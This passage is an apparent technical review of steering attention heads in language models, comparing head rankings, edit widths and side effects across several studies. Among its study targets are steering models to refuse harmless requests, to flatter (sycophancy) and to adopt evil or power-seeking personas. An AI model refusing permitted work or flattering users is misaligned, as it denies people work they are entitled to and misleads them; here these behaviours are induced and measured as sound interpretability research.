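The researchers steered by multiplying the outputs of the top heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2 at every token position. This strengthens whatever each head already outputs, so the same edit can work for all four versions of the task. A fixed steering vector couldn't, because it would push towards the same token every time.

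The circuit ranking used activation patching. With $r$ as the right answer to the original prompt and $r'$ as the answer to the contrasting one, each head's score was

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P_{\text{patched}}(r') - P_{\text{clean}}(r')}{P_{\text{clean}}(r')} + \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(r) - P_{\text{patched}}(r)}{P_{\text{patched}}(r)}\right].$$

If patching lowers the right token's probability from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises the wrong token's from 0.05 to 0.3, the two terms are 5 and 0.5, and the head scores 2.75. The score can be very large when the wrong token starts out extremely unlikely, so a few prompts where the model is confident could dominate an average. Unlike RASTEER, this ranking also counts heads that affect the answer only through later heads.

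The researchers steered up to 60 heads from each ranking. The results for four parentheses were:

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Direct-effect ranking | Circuit ranking | Circuit found for four parentheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0% | Little gain | No gain | No |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0% | About 100% | No gain | No |
| GPT-2 Large | 0% | About 100% | No gain | No |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | About 100% | Similar to direct effect | No |
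| Llama2-7b | 1% | About 100% | Similar to direct effect | No |
| Pythia-6.9b | 83% | About 100% | Similar to direct effect | Yes |
| CodeLlama-7b | 87% | About 100% | Similar to direct effect | Yes |

The circuit ranking therefore worked in the four models with more than a billion parameters and failed in the three smaller ones. The last column suggests that it failed because patching can't find the heads behind a right answer that the model never gives. For the GPT-2 models, the ranking had to rely on circuits for easier versions of the task. But this can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 XL's circuit ranking worked even though the model had circuits only for one and two parentheses. That may be because many of its top circuit heads were also at the top of the direct-effect ranking.

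The successful edits were small, and some circuits were much larger. Amplifying five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy on three parentheses from 0% to 100%, and amplifying ten was enough on four parentheses in most of the models. In CodeLlama, preserving 90% of the normal score for four parentheses took 152 heads, but amplifying five brought accuracy to about 100%. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the circuit count includes a head separately at each token position, while the steering edit changed the head at all positions at once. Producing a behaviour from scratch is also harder than strengthening one the model mostly has. Still, the example shows that a steering edit doesn't have to be as large as the circuit.

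### Two sets that both work, and five heads that do harm

The top heads in the two rankings often differed, even when both rankings worked. In CodeLlama, the rankings had three of their top five heads in common, and amplifying only those three brought accuracy to about 100%. Amplifying only the shared heads was also enough in Llama2-7b.

In Pythia-6.9b, the two rankings shared one head, and amplifying it alone had no effect. The researchers then removed it from both rankings, which left two sets of four heads with none in common. Amplifying either set alone brought accuracy to about 100%.

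This is evidence of redundancy, since steering either of at least two separate groups of heads can produce the behaviour. This redundancy makes steering easier because, as with OR-type dependence, a researcher can use either group and doesn't need both. Pythia also started at 83%, so each group only had to change the answer on about one prompt in six. The result doesn't show that either group would take over if the other stopped working, because the researchers amplified heads and didn't remove any.

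In GPT-2 Medium, steering additional circuit heads reduced accuracy. Amplifying the model's top ten heads by direct effect brought accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%. When the researchers also amplified five heads from the circuit list that act at earlier token positions and can't affect the output directly, accuracy fell to 4%. With five more such heads, it fell to nearly zero.

The added heads' outputs affect where later heads attend and what they copy, so amplifying those outputs can disrupt the heads that were producing the right answer. A smaller multiplier on the added heads might have done less damage. The number of heads can't be the problem, because amplifying the top 60 heads by direct effect also worked in this model.

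This is the closest the study comes to testing a wider set of heads against a narrower one, and the wider set performed far worse. It doesn't test the circuit-plus-backups reading, because the added heads were parts of the circuit, not substitutes for the heads already in use. It does support the reading that the best heads to steer only partly overlap with the circuit, since a head can be necessary for a behaviour and still be a poor target for steering.

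Wider edits also slightly lowered performance on other tasks. The researchers tested the three 7-billion-parameter models on HumanEval, a standard test of programming ability. Amplifying the top 20 heads left CodeLlama and Pythia within a point of their normal scores and raised Llama2-7b's score from 11.6% to 17.1%. Amplifying 60 heads lowered the CodeLlama and Pythia scores by 1 to 1.5 points.

The haiku researcher couldn't copy this method exactly because it needs a known correct token at a known position, and frank criticism can begin with almost any word. She could use the log-probability of a whole critical reply, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do in generative causal mediation, but that score also includes the effects heads have through other heads. The parentheses results give her a reason to check, before amplifying a high-scoring head, whether it contributes to the reply directly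 or only prepares information for later heads.

### Secure code: causal effect against probe accuracy

Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, compared steering heads chosen by two different rankings with steering a whole layer. They wanted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write Python with fewer security flaws, and they studied five kinds of flaw separately. One ranking used the accuracy of a probe that distinguished safe code from vulnerable code. The other used ablation. They zeroed one head at a time while the model processed a safe and a vulnerable answer to the same request, and measured how much the model's preference for the safe answer fell.

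A head's probe rank had almost no correlation with its causal effect for any kind of flaw, and the head with the largest causal effect came somewhere between about 65th and 250th in the probe ranking. Yan and Yao ablated only the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, out of 1,024. If probe accuracy predicts causal effect so poorly, many influential heads are probably among the 768 they left out. They also ablated each head alone, so any dormant backups among the 256 would have scored low.

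They steered with differences in means, trying 16 to 128 heads at several strengths. For whole-layer steering, they added the vector to the residual stream at the layer with the most accurate probe. Each cell below gives the percentage of programs with the flaw, followed by the percentage that did what the user had asked:

| Flaw | No steering | Whole layer | Probe-ranked heads | Causally ranked heads |
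|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 32.9 / 72.9 | 28.6 / 70.0 | 34.3 / 77.1 | 27.1 / 54.3 |
| Cross-site scripting | 54.9 / 90.2 | 23.5 / 74.5 | 52.9 / 90.2 | 17.6 / 78.4 |
| Code injection | 51.0 / 25.5 | 51.0 / 25.5 | 45.1 / 25.5 | 33.3 / 9.8 |
| Improper certificate checks | 5.9 / 41.2 | 2.0 / 56.9 | 9.8 / 55.2 | 7.8 / 60.8 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 64.7 / 58.8 | 39.2 / 70.6 | 23.5 / 70.6 | 19.6 / 54.9 |
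| Average | 41.9 / 57.7 | 28.9 / 59.5 | 33.1 / 63.7 | 21.1 / 51.6 |

Steering the causally ranked heads reduced flaws by 20.8 points on average, compared with 13.0 for steering the whole layer and 8.8 for steering the probe-ranked heads. It worked best on four of the five flaws, but it also lowered correctness by 6 points, while the other two methods raised it.

Yan and Yao multiply the correctness rate by the share of programs without the flaw. Steering the heads chosen by either ranking gives an average score of 42.2, and steering the whole layer gives 43.6, compared with 32.3 for the unsteered model. Causal ranking found heads with a stronger effect on the target, but it didn't give a better overall score.

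Differences in steering strength may also explain some of the gap. Yan and Yao chose the number of heads and the strength that gave each method its best combined score on the same 51 to 70 test questions they used to report results. For cross-site scripting, they steered the causally ranked heads twice as strongly as the probe-ranked ones. With so few questions, a single program can change a result by up to 2 points.

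To recover the lost correctness, a method called DuoSteer combines the first vector with a second, computed from the difference between correct and incorrect programs that were all safe. It applies the second vector to the heads with the largest causal effect on correctness, which are mostly different from those used for the first. For path traversal, only 4 of the 32 heads in one set were also in the other. DuoSteer raised the average combined score to 57.9. On unsafe deserialisation, it eliminated the detected flaws and brought correctness to 94%.

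DuoSteer works better than steering with the safety vector alone and usually edits more heads, but this doesn't support wider steering because the extra heads received a different vector for a different purpose. Nothing suggests that they were backups for the safety heads. When Yan and Yao used only the safety vector, 32 or 64 causally ranked heads gave the best combined score, although they also tried 128. DuoSteer's better results mainly show that side effects may need a separate edit at different heads.

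These tests compare rankings and kinds of edit, but none compares a circuit with a larger set of heads. Steering the whole layer makes the edit in one place, though the vector can affect every later head. The head edits are spread over many layers. Yan and Yao also report that editing random heads didn't reduce the flaws, which matches what Wang and Veitch found with ordinary vectors.

### When the vector doesn't work

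Comparing two sets of heads is informative only if steering works for at least one of them. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for vectors that would make a model reason correctly. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a puzzle in which it has to combine some of six numbers to reach a target. The model can go back to an earlier step when it gets stuck, and it solved 71% of the puzzles.

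Probes trained on the model's activations could predict whether it would succeed. By the end of an attempt, a probe ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. Nwadike and colleagues then built steering vectors in three ways. They used the weights of a probe, as other researchers had done for truthfulness and sycophancy, they took differences in means, and they trained a vector directly to make correct answers more likely.

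To test whether the choice of heads mattered, they compared the heads that best separated correct from incorrect attempts with randomly chosen heads. They used 512 puzzles for each setting and varied the number of heads. The heads chosen for separation had no consistent advantage over the random ones, either in the final answer or in whether the next step left the puzzle solvable.

Other tests suggest why. In the best settings for final answers, steering fixed five of 256 puzzles and spoiled three or four others. Steering all 22 heads with probe vectors fixed three puzzles and spoiled seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since the vectors did almost nothing useful at any heads, the experiment couldn't show whether one set of heads was better than another, only that steering more heads doesn't make an ineffective vector work.

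Even the trained vectors failed, although Wang and Veitch had succeeded with trained edits at random heads. One possible reason is that their edits could vary in strength with the input, while Nwadike and colleagues added a fixed vector. The goals also differ. A model may already encode the truthful answer to a question and only need steering to output it, whereas the next correct step in a puzzle depends on the numbers, so no single direction can represent it. Dutta and colleagues found a less severe failure in larger models, where steering the heads that best indicated correctness barely improved accuracy.

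### When hundreds of heads tie for first place

Probe rankings can also fail because the probes are too accurate. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested several steering methods, including ITI, on five simple constraints: write in lowercase, use one sentence, avoid commas, end with a question, and end with a particular sentence. For each constraint, they trained probes to distinguish prompts with the instruction from prompts without it. They then removed the instruction and tried to produce the same behaviour by steering.

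In Qwen3-8B, between 643 and 745 of the 1,152 heads had perfect probes, depending on the constraint. ITI steered only 48 heads, so the tie-breaking rule determined which of the hundreds of tied heads it used. For a separate safety task, the benchmark breaks ties by layer and head number, which is unrelated to how well a head steers. Sheng and Fu ran into the same problem with tied scores.

The two kinds of prompt were easy for the probes to tell apart because they differed by a whole instruction. A head could encode the extra words without helping the model follow them. Cai and colleagues also measured each probe's accuracy on only 40 examples, so the smallest possible difference between two scores was 2.5 points.

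The resulting edits were nearly useless. The table shows how often the models met the constraint with a coherent and adequate answer, averaged over the five constraints:

| Model | No steering | ITI, 48 heads | Difference in means, residual stream | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2% | 3.2% | 38.0% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5% | 1.4% | 26.4% | 90.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.5% | 0.5% | 33.4% | 89.9% |

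The gap between steering the 48 heads and steering the residual stream is weak evidence that steering must be broad. If the choice of heads was close to arbitrary, the gap is a poor guide to what 48 well-chosen heads could do. Strength is also on a different scale in each method. Cai and colleagues compared one narrow selection of heads with a different kind of edit. To test whether breadth matters, they would have needed to steer other sets of 48 heads, and then larger sets, with the same kind of vector.

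Some of the failure was unrelated to the choice of heads. No internal method, even those that edited the whole residual stream, got a model to end its answer with the required sentence. A fixed vector may be a poor way to produce an exact string of words, however many heads it reaches.

Cai and colleagues suggest using harder examples for the probes and choosing heads by the measured effect of an edit on held-out examples. The haiku researcher has good reason to do both, because her prompts differ by one word, "love" or "hate", and hundreds of heads may detect that word without influencing the review. If she ranked her 1,024 heads with probes, hundreds might tie at 100% accuracy, and the ten she chose might be no better than a random choice.

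## Steering tests that vary the number of heads

To learn whether ten heads are too few, a researcher has to compare steering ten with steering more. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind to evaluate generative causal mediation, their method of choosing heads. They used three tasks, including the haiku task.

### Generative causal mediation

The other two tasks were getting a model to refuse harmless requests and getting it to answer in verse. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used three chat models with 10.7 to 14 billion parameters. For each model and task, they ranked the heads in five ways, edited them in three ways, and tried 12 different fractions of the heads at ten steering strengths. They tested each of the resulting 16,200 settings on 50 prompts.

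The five rankings of heads used activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts (which set each head's output to zero instead of swapping it), probes, and a random order. The three edits were the usual difference in means, a scaled average that replaces the head's output, and ReFT, which learns an edit by training.

A reply succeeded only if the judge model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency, so a frank but slightly clumsy review of a haiku failed. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 82% to 95% of examples, depending on the grade.

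Averaged over all the settings, the success rate was 0.40 for both kinds of patching, 0.34 for probes, 0.27 for random heads and 0.26 for knockouts. These averages include strengths that were much too low or too high, and settings that steered every head, where the ranking makes no difference. They show how often a ranking works across a wide range of settings rather than how well it works at its best.

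The gaps also depend on the task. Averaging the difference-in-means results over the three models gives:

| Task | Activation patching | Probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franker criticism of haiku | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Answering in verse | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Randomly chosen heads did almost as well as probes on verse, and they did well on the haiku task in absolute terms. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report that steering a random 3% of the heads could produce frank criticism every time. So if the haiku researcher succeeds with her ten heads, her success is little evidence that she found the right ones.

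The ranking of heads mattered less when the edit was trained. With differences in means, at least one of the three causal rankings beat probes or random heads in 94% of comparisons, but with ReFT this fell to 44%. Wang and Veitch's results with trained edits at random heads also suggest that ranking matters less for trained edits.

### Whether 5% of the heads is enough

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report at least 80% success from steering at most 5% of the heads, except for refusal in the SOLAR model. Their list of best settings isn't enough to check this claim, because it gives only the most successful setting that used less than 10% of the heads for each model, task and kind of edit. In 17 of the 27 cases, that setting used 6% to 9% of the heads, so the list would omit any smaller share that also reached 80%.

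Leaving out the SOLAR exception, five of the eight model-task pairs have a listed setting with at most 5% of the heads and at least 80% success, but three of those five relied on ReFT. With differences in means, only the haiku task had its best result at 5% of the heads or below. Qwen reached 100% success with 2% of the heads at strength 6, and SOLAR reached 100% with 1% at strength 9. In a model with 1,024 heads, 1% is about ten heads.

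The other seven best settings for differences in means used 6% to 9% of the heads. Four of them used 9%, the largest share on the list, so editing more heads might have worked better.

This doesn't show that the extra heads were backups. Going from 1% to 9% adds the heads with the next-highest patching scores, but a dormant backup would score close to zero. Each extra head also increases the total steering applied. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that steering a larger share of heads, or steering more strongly, raised success up to a point, after which it levelled off and then fell.

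They also chose and tested these settings on the same prompts. On new prompts, the success rate was 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and only 10% to 30% for sycophancy. The new sycophancy prompts contained experts' opinions and no haiku, so a set of heads large enough for one kind of flattery may be too small for another.

### Steering every head

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also steered all the heads at once at a strength of 1. On some models and tasks, this worked as well as steering a few selected heads at a much higher strength. It also lowered scores only slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Steering heads chosen by the rankings that gave the smallest effective sets tended to lower those scores the most.

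The simplified model of strength and width suggests one reason. If all heads were alike, steering 9% of them at strength 10 would give nearly the same total push as steering all of them at strength 1 (0.9 compared with 1), but the sum of the squared pushes would be nine times as large. Real heads aren't alike, and the selected ones should be more effective than average, so the true difference for the same effect is probably smaller.

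It isn't very surprising that steering every head works. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues computed a separate vector for each token position and added it at that position. At strength 1, each head moves by the average difference between "love" prompts and "hate" prompts, so the edit comes close to changing the word in the prompt. The edit can also overshoot, because later heads respond to the edits at earlier heads and also receive their own vectors.

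That may be why steering every head sometimes made replies less fluent or less relevant. The harm varied across models and tasks, and the MMLU scores are weak evidence that it was small, because a model can evidently choose between four options even when it can no longer write coherently. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered models towards six personas and found that MMLU scores mostly changed by less than half a percent, even when the models' open-ended text had become incoherent.

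Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conjecture that steering every head will fail for more ambitious goals, such as controlling several concepts at once or a more specific concept, and that researchers will then need to find the right heads. They didn't test this. The conjecture is plausible because a difference in means across the whole model captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts. The prompts in the haiku task differ by a single word, but prompts for a subtler goal would be harder to match so closely.

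### Three heads for a persona

Izawa and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison of narrow and wide edits. Their personas included humorous, sycophantic and evil ones, and their main models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In each model, they looked for the attention layer after which the persona's direction in the residual stream changed sharply and then stayed stable. They then scored every head in that layer by how much it contributed to the layer's overall persona vector:

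$$s_h = \big(W_O^{h} v^{h}\big) \cdot \sum_{h'} W_O^{h'} v^{h'}$$

The same three heads had high scores for every persona, and Izawa and colleagues named them Style Modulation Heads. The score measures only how closely vectors align, so they also tested the heads by ablation. When they zeroed the high-scoring heads in three layers, the model largely stopped showing a persona it had been instructed to adopt. Zeroing random heads had no such effect. Any backups the model had for these heads didn't restore the persona.

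Next, they compared steering the three heads with steering the layer's whole attention output, which amounts to steering every head in the layer. They tried a range of strengths for each edit. Then they averaged the strongest persona score that each edit could reach while a judge still rated the text at least 80 out of 100 for coherence. For the humorous persona in Qwen, the results were:

| Edit | Average persona score |
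|---|---|
| Residual stream after the feed-forward block | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| All heads in the layer | 28.9 |
| Three heads | 60.7 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 |

Steering the three heads gave the best score in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. In the other three Llama tests, which all involved strengthening a harmful persona, editing the residual stream after attention did best.

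The comparison is good because the wide set includes the narrow one and both edits have the same limit on incoherence. The additional heads mostly did harm. But all the heads were in one layer, so they couldn't compensate for one another. Heads in later layers could have compensated for either edit, and Izawa and colleagues didn't test whether adding those later heads would help.

The last row of the table adds heads whose persona vectors point against the layer's total. Izawa and colleagues thought including them might keep the text coherent, but it mostly lowered the score. Adding an opposing head's own vector makes that head oppose the persona more strongly, much like the invented head with $g = -1$. Extra heads also spoiled a working edit in the parentheses study.

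Three heads may not be enough in other models. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, Izawa and colleagues found Style Modulation Heads in several layers.

### Eight heads for arithmetic

Steering a small, fixed number of heads goes back to inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023. Later researchers have mostly edited the heads in the same way but looked for better methods than probes to choose them.

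In COMPASS, Dutta and colleagues compared two ways of choosing eight heads to steer. Steering heads chosen by probes lowered accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and mathematics test, while steering heads chosen by their expected effect on the next token raised it in all nine. The number of heads can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both methods.

They also varied the number on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using Llama-3.1-8B:

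| Heads steered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0% |
| 1 | 75.1% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 4 | 81.9% |
| 8 | 83.7% |

Steering one head produced about 10 of the 18.7 points gained. Dutta and colleagues kept the strength per head fixed, so each added head also increased the total steering strength. Steering the best head alone more strongly might have produced some of the remaining gain.

This edit favours a small number of heads because the best heads were near the end of the model. When Dutta and colleagues compared ranges of layers in Llama, editing the final layer alone worked best. No later heads can compensate for an edit to that layer, so the experiment hardly tests the argument from redundancy.

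The behaviour also depends heavily on the first word of the reply. Dutta and colleagues had told the models to answer directly, and the correct replies tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total milk collected". The edit makes such openings more likely. After writing one, the model usually works through the problem in a few lines, so a small edit that changes the opening may be enough. No single opening word would similarly lead a model to write a frank review of a haiku.

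### More than a third of the heads for shorter reasoning

At the other extreme, *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* reports the best results from steering about 38% of the heads. Its method, CREST, is meant to stop reasoning models from repeatedly checking and reconsidering their work. The researchers labelled a reasoning step as non-linear if it contained a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". They trained a probe on each head to detect these steps and ranked the heads by probe accuracy.

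After each step, CREST removes the part of a selected head's output $x$ that lies along the head's non-linear direction $v$, and then restores the original length:

$$x \leftarrow \lVert x\rVert\,\frac{x - (x\cdot v)\,v}{\lVert x - (x\cdot v)\,v\rVert}$$

This leaves no strength to adjust, so the only way to make the edit stronger is to include more heads. The 38% could therefore reflect a need for a stronger edit rather than for more heads.

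But CREST also removes a signal, so redundancy could explain the 38% too. The published results fit both explanations equally well. Subtracting more than the whole component from fewer heads could have distinguished between them.

The 38% figure is also somewhat uncertain, because the researchers chose it using two models on 90 competition problems that were also among their reported tests. With this setting, the smaller model solved two more problems than it did without steering, and its reasoning was 21% shorter. The larger model solved the same number as it did without steering, and its reasoning was 31% shorter.

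An earlier experiment in the same work edited a much smaller share of the heads, only 7%, and let the researchers adjust the strength of the edit. Editing these heads clearly changed the same behaviour, the number of steps the model took, whereas editing the 7% with the least accurate probes made little difference.

### A reported threshold of eight heads

If a behaviour did not change with seven heads but changed completely with eight, that would be strong evidence for a minimum width. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports this result for an error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the model picks 9.11 in one question format and answers correctly in another.

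Sandoval copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the format that worked into the one that failed. Copying all 32 heads corrected the answer. Sandoval reports that copying any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads also corrected it, but copying only seven never did, and copying the odd-numbered heads never helped.

The report contradicts itself on the central point. According to the introduction, the repair needs all 32 heads, and no smaller set has even partial success. But one figure shows each even-numbered head succeeding alone, while a table gives single heads a success rate of zero. The main text also describes one prompt format as always failing, but the appendix presents that format as the one that works.

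The reported number of trials is also inconsistent with the described method. Sandoval describes testing every combination of even-numbered heads and every combination of odd-numbered heads, 50 times each. Each group has 65,535 combinations, so this would take more than six million trials, but Sandoval reports just over 3,000. The model also ran at temperature 0, where it should give the same answer to the same prompt each time, so a thousand successes on one question are little more evidence than one.

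Sandoval tried five pairs of numbers. Only two produced the error in the failing format, and the repair worked for one of those two. A division between odd-numbered and even-numbered heads would also be surprising, because the numbering of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary.

Even if the threshold is real, it applies to copied activations, not steering vectors. Sandoval didn't test whether changing four heads by twice as much would be enough. The study's only steering vectors were for eight neurons, and they had no effect on the error.

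### The most effective heads can do the most damage

Choosing fewer heads doesn't necessarily make an edit safer. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied edits to a head's query, which change where the head attends. Adding $\lambda r$ to the query changes the head's attention score for token $j$ by

$$\frac{\lambda\, r\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $k_j$ is the token's key vector and $d$ is its length in numbers. If every score changed equally, the attention weights would stay the same. The edit therefore works only by moving attention from some tokens to others, and it can move attention away from tokens that the model needs.

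Luo and colleagues saw this happen on arithmetic problems. They steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards seeking power and then asked it about a pizza delivery that cost $15. The steered model replied that the problem didn't give the cost of the pizza. It made false claims of this kind in 11% of its answers, and its accuracy fell from 75% to 53%.

To find the heads responsible, they recorded which tokens each head attends to most on ordinary tasks. They then gave each head a risk score, which measures how strongly its steering vector shifts attention between those tokens and the rest. In one experiment they steered the model towards truthful answers and measured the damage by its average accuracy on mathematics and common-sense questions:

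| Heads steered | Truthfulness score | Accuracy on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1 | 72.9 |
| The 20% with the highest risk | 54.5 | 43.8 |
| The other 80% | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| All | 65.6 | 29.3 |
| All, with the harmful part removed from the riskiest 20% | 64.1 | 62.6 |

Steering the riskiest heads raised truthfulness by 8.4 points and lowered accuracy by 29.1 points. Steering the other heads, which were four times as numerous, raised truthfulness by 12.1 points and lowered accuracy by 16.3. Per head, steering the riskiest heads was almost three times as effective and about seven times as damaging. Luo and colleagues also compared the riskiest heads with equal numbers of heads chosen by how well they distinguished the behaviour. Steering the riskiest heads again had the larger effect and did more harm.

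Keeping only the most effective heads may therefore mean keeping the most harmful ones. In this experiment, steering the broader group produced more truthfulness and less damage. Steering every head worked better still once Luo and colleagues had removed the harmful part of the vectors at the risky heads. When they instead shortened the original vectors by the same amount without changing their direction, truthfulness was similar but accuracy on other tasks was only 36.4%, so shorter vectors alone don't explain the improvement.

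The table also gives some evidence on whether unsteered heads counteract an edit. If each group had been counteracting edits to the other, steering both together might have gained much more than the sum of the separate gains, 20.5 points. Steering every head gained 19.5 points, which suggests little counteraction. However, this is only one task at one steering strength, and steered heads can still react to each other. The test also edited queries, and edits to a head's output may behave differently.

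### Why the counts can't be compared

The numbers of heads in these studies answer different questions:

| Behaviour | Heads steered | Strength | Limit on side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism, refusal or verse | 1% to 9% in the best settings | Best of ten | Replies had to be fluent and relevant |
| Persona | 3 | Varied | Coherence of at least 80 out of 100 |
| School mathematics | 8 | Chosen on separate problems | None apart from accuracy |
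| Less reconsidering | About 38% | Fixed by the method | None apart from accuracy and length |

A stronger push can make up for steering fewer heads, so the number of heads means little without knowing how hard they were pushed. The limit on side effects matters just as much, because it determines how strong the push can be. If a researcher tolerates rambling, pushing three heads very hard may be enough, but if she requires fluent text, she may need to spread the push over thirty. Some behaviours are also easier to change than others, as the success of random heads on the haiku task shows.

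Dutta and colleagues dealt with part of this problem when they compared ranges of layers. They adjusted the strength so that each set of heads $S$ received the same total dose,

$$D = \alpha \sum_{h \in S} \lVert W_O^{h} v^{h} \rVert ,$$

here written for difference-in-means vectors. This adds up the lengths of the vectors that the heads write into the residual stream. But it ignores their directions. Two heads that write equal and opposite vectors of length 3 have a dose of $6\alpha$, although in the same layer they cancel out completely. Equal doses can also do unequal harm, as the risky heads show. It is therefore safer to do as Izawa and colleagues did and compare the effects of different edits at the same level of side effects.

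For the haiku researcher, a fair comparison would keep the model, the prompts and the method of computing vectors the same, and vary only the heads and the strength. She could test five sets:

1. Her ten heads.
2. The same ten plus ten backups, found by removing the first ten and scoring the rest again.
3. The same ten plus the ten with the next-highest patching scores.
4. The same ten plus ten random heads.
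5. Every head in the model.

For each set, she would try about ten strengths on one group of prompts and measure how much franker the reviews became. She would also measure fluency, relevance and whether the model now criticised haiku that deserved praise. Then, for each set, she would pick the strongest setting that stayed within the same limits, and compare the five settings on new prompts.

If the redundancy argument is right, the second set should clearly beat the third and fourth. If all three larger sets beat the original ten by a similar margin, the gain probably comes from spreading the steering across more heads. If the original ten do as well as any of them, she has no reason to steer more heads. None of these studies included a set like the second, so none tests the argument directly.

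With 50 prompts, the search over strengths would require 2,500 steered replies, compared with the 810,000 that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues generated. Finding the backups would add only minutes.

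## Tracing how a steering vector acts inside the model

Circuit discovery usually shows how an unsteered model produces a behaviour, but a steering vector may change that behaviour through other components. A researcher can identify the components the vector acts through by running circuit discovery on the steered model. Components that pass on the vector's effect get positive scores, and those that oppose it get negative scores.

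### Finding the circuit that steering uses

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering vectors act inside three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The vectors they studied control whether a model refuses a request.

Ordinary activation patching compares runs on two different prompts. Here both runs process the same prompt and the same reply, and only one of them includes the vector, so every difference between them comes from steering. At each token of the reply, the measure $m$ is the logit of the token that the steered model prefers minus the logit of the token that the unsteered model prefers. Cheng and colleagues skip tokens on which the two agree. They estimate the effect of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$ as

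$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}(u,v) = \big(u_{\text{steered}} - u_{\text{unsteered}}\big)\cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\bigg|_{\text{strength } i\alpha/10} .$$

This is attribution patching with the gradient averaged over ten steering strengths, from a tenth of full strength to full strength. A single gradient from the unsteered model could miss a component that responds only to stronger steering.

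To test a circuit, they steer the model while holding every connection outside the circuit at its unsteered value. If $m$ is −4 without steering, 6 with steering, and 4.5 when only the circuit's connections can change, the circuit recovers 85% of the effect.

Recovering that much took about a tenth of the connections (8% to 11%, depending on the model). Steering through only the other connections had almost no effect. Including them added the last 15%, so on balance they help the steering slightly rather than resist it. This counts against step 4 of the argument from redundancy, at least for refusal.

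A circuit with a tenth of the connections can still include most of the heads. In the Gemma model, the search covered 8,790 connections among the 88 heads and 11 feed-forward blocks from the steering layer onwards. The circuit contained 900 of these connections, enough for several per head.

Cheng and colleagues repeated the search with two vectors that they had trained instead of computing from averages. The three vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42 (1 would mean the same direction). But about 90% or more of the connections in one vector's circuit also appeared in another's, and each circuit carried most of the other vectors' effects. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10% of the effects. All three vectors entered at the same layer, which may account for much of the agreement. If this holds for other behaviours,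 computing the haiku vector by a different method would mostly leave the same later heads carrying its effect.

### Why one vector reaches every later head

Suppose a researcher adds $\alpha s$ to the residual stream at every token position. Because the stream is a running sum, the vector is still there when later layers read it. Leaving normalisation aside, a later head now copies

$$\sum_j A_{ij} W_V (x_j + \alpha s) = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j + \alpha W_V s ,$$

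since its attention weights sum to one. The head therefore writes an extra $\alpha W_O W_V s$ to the stream, whatever the prompt says and wherever the head attends. Normalisation rescales this term without changing its direction. Cheng and colleagues call it the head's steering value vector.

One edit to the stream thus has much the same direct effect as adding a different fixed vector to the output of every later head. The same is true of edits to heads. If the haiku researcher edits ten heads in layer 12, she affects every head from layer 13 onwards. The number of heads she edits and the number she affects are very different. (If she edits only one token position, a later head picks up the change in proportion to how much it attends there.)

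A vector can also change where later heads attend. To measure how much this matters, Cheng and colleagues ran the unsteered model at each step, stored its attention weights, and forced the steered model to use them. They blocked other parts of the vector's effect in similar ways:

| Blocked part of the effect | Average loss of steering performance |
|---|---|
| All changes in where heads attend | 8.8% |
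| All changes in the values that heads copy | 64.0% |
| The vector's direct contribution to those values | 47.0% |
| The vector's direct contribution to feed-forward blocks | 45.2% |

Steering made the three models refuse 97% to 100% of harmless requests. They still refused 86% to 97% when attention was frozen, but only 1% to 51% when the copied values were frozen.

Attention may matter so little partly because the vector is the same at every position. It adds the same amount to every key, which raises all of a head's attention scores about equally, and equal increases don't change the softmax's output. Position encodings and normalisation make this cancellation inexact, and the vector still changes the queries. Freezing attention might prevent the kind of damage that Luo and colleagues found when they steered queries, while weakening the steering only slightly, though nobody seems to have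 tested this.

The table also shows that the vector's direct effect on feed-forward blocks mattered about as much as its direct effect on the values that heads copy, so counting heads would leave out a large part of the mechanism.

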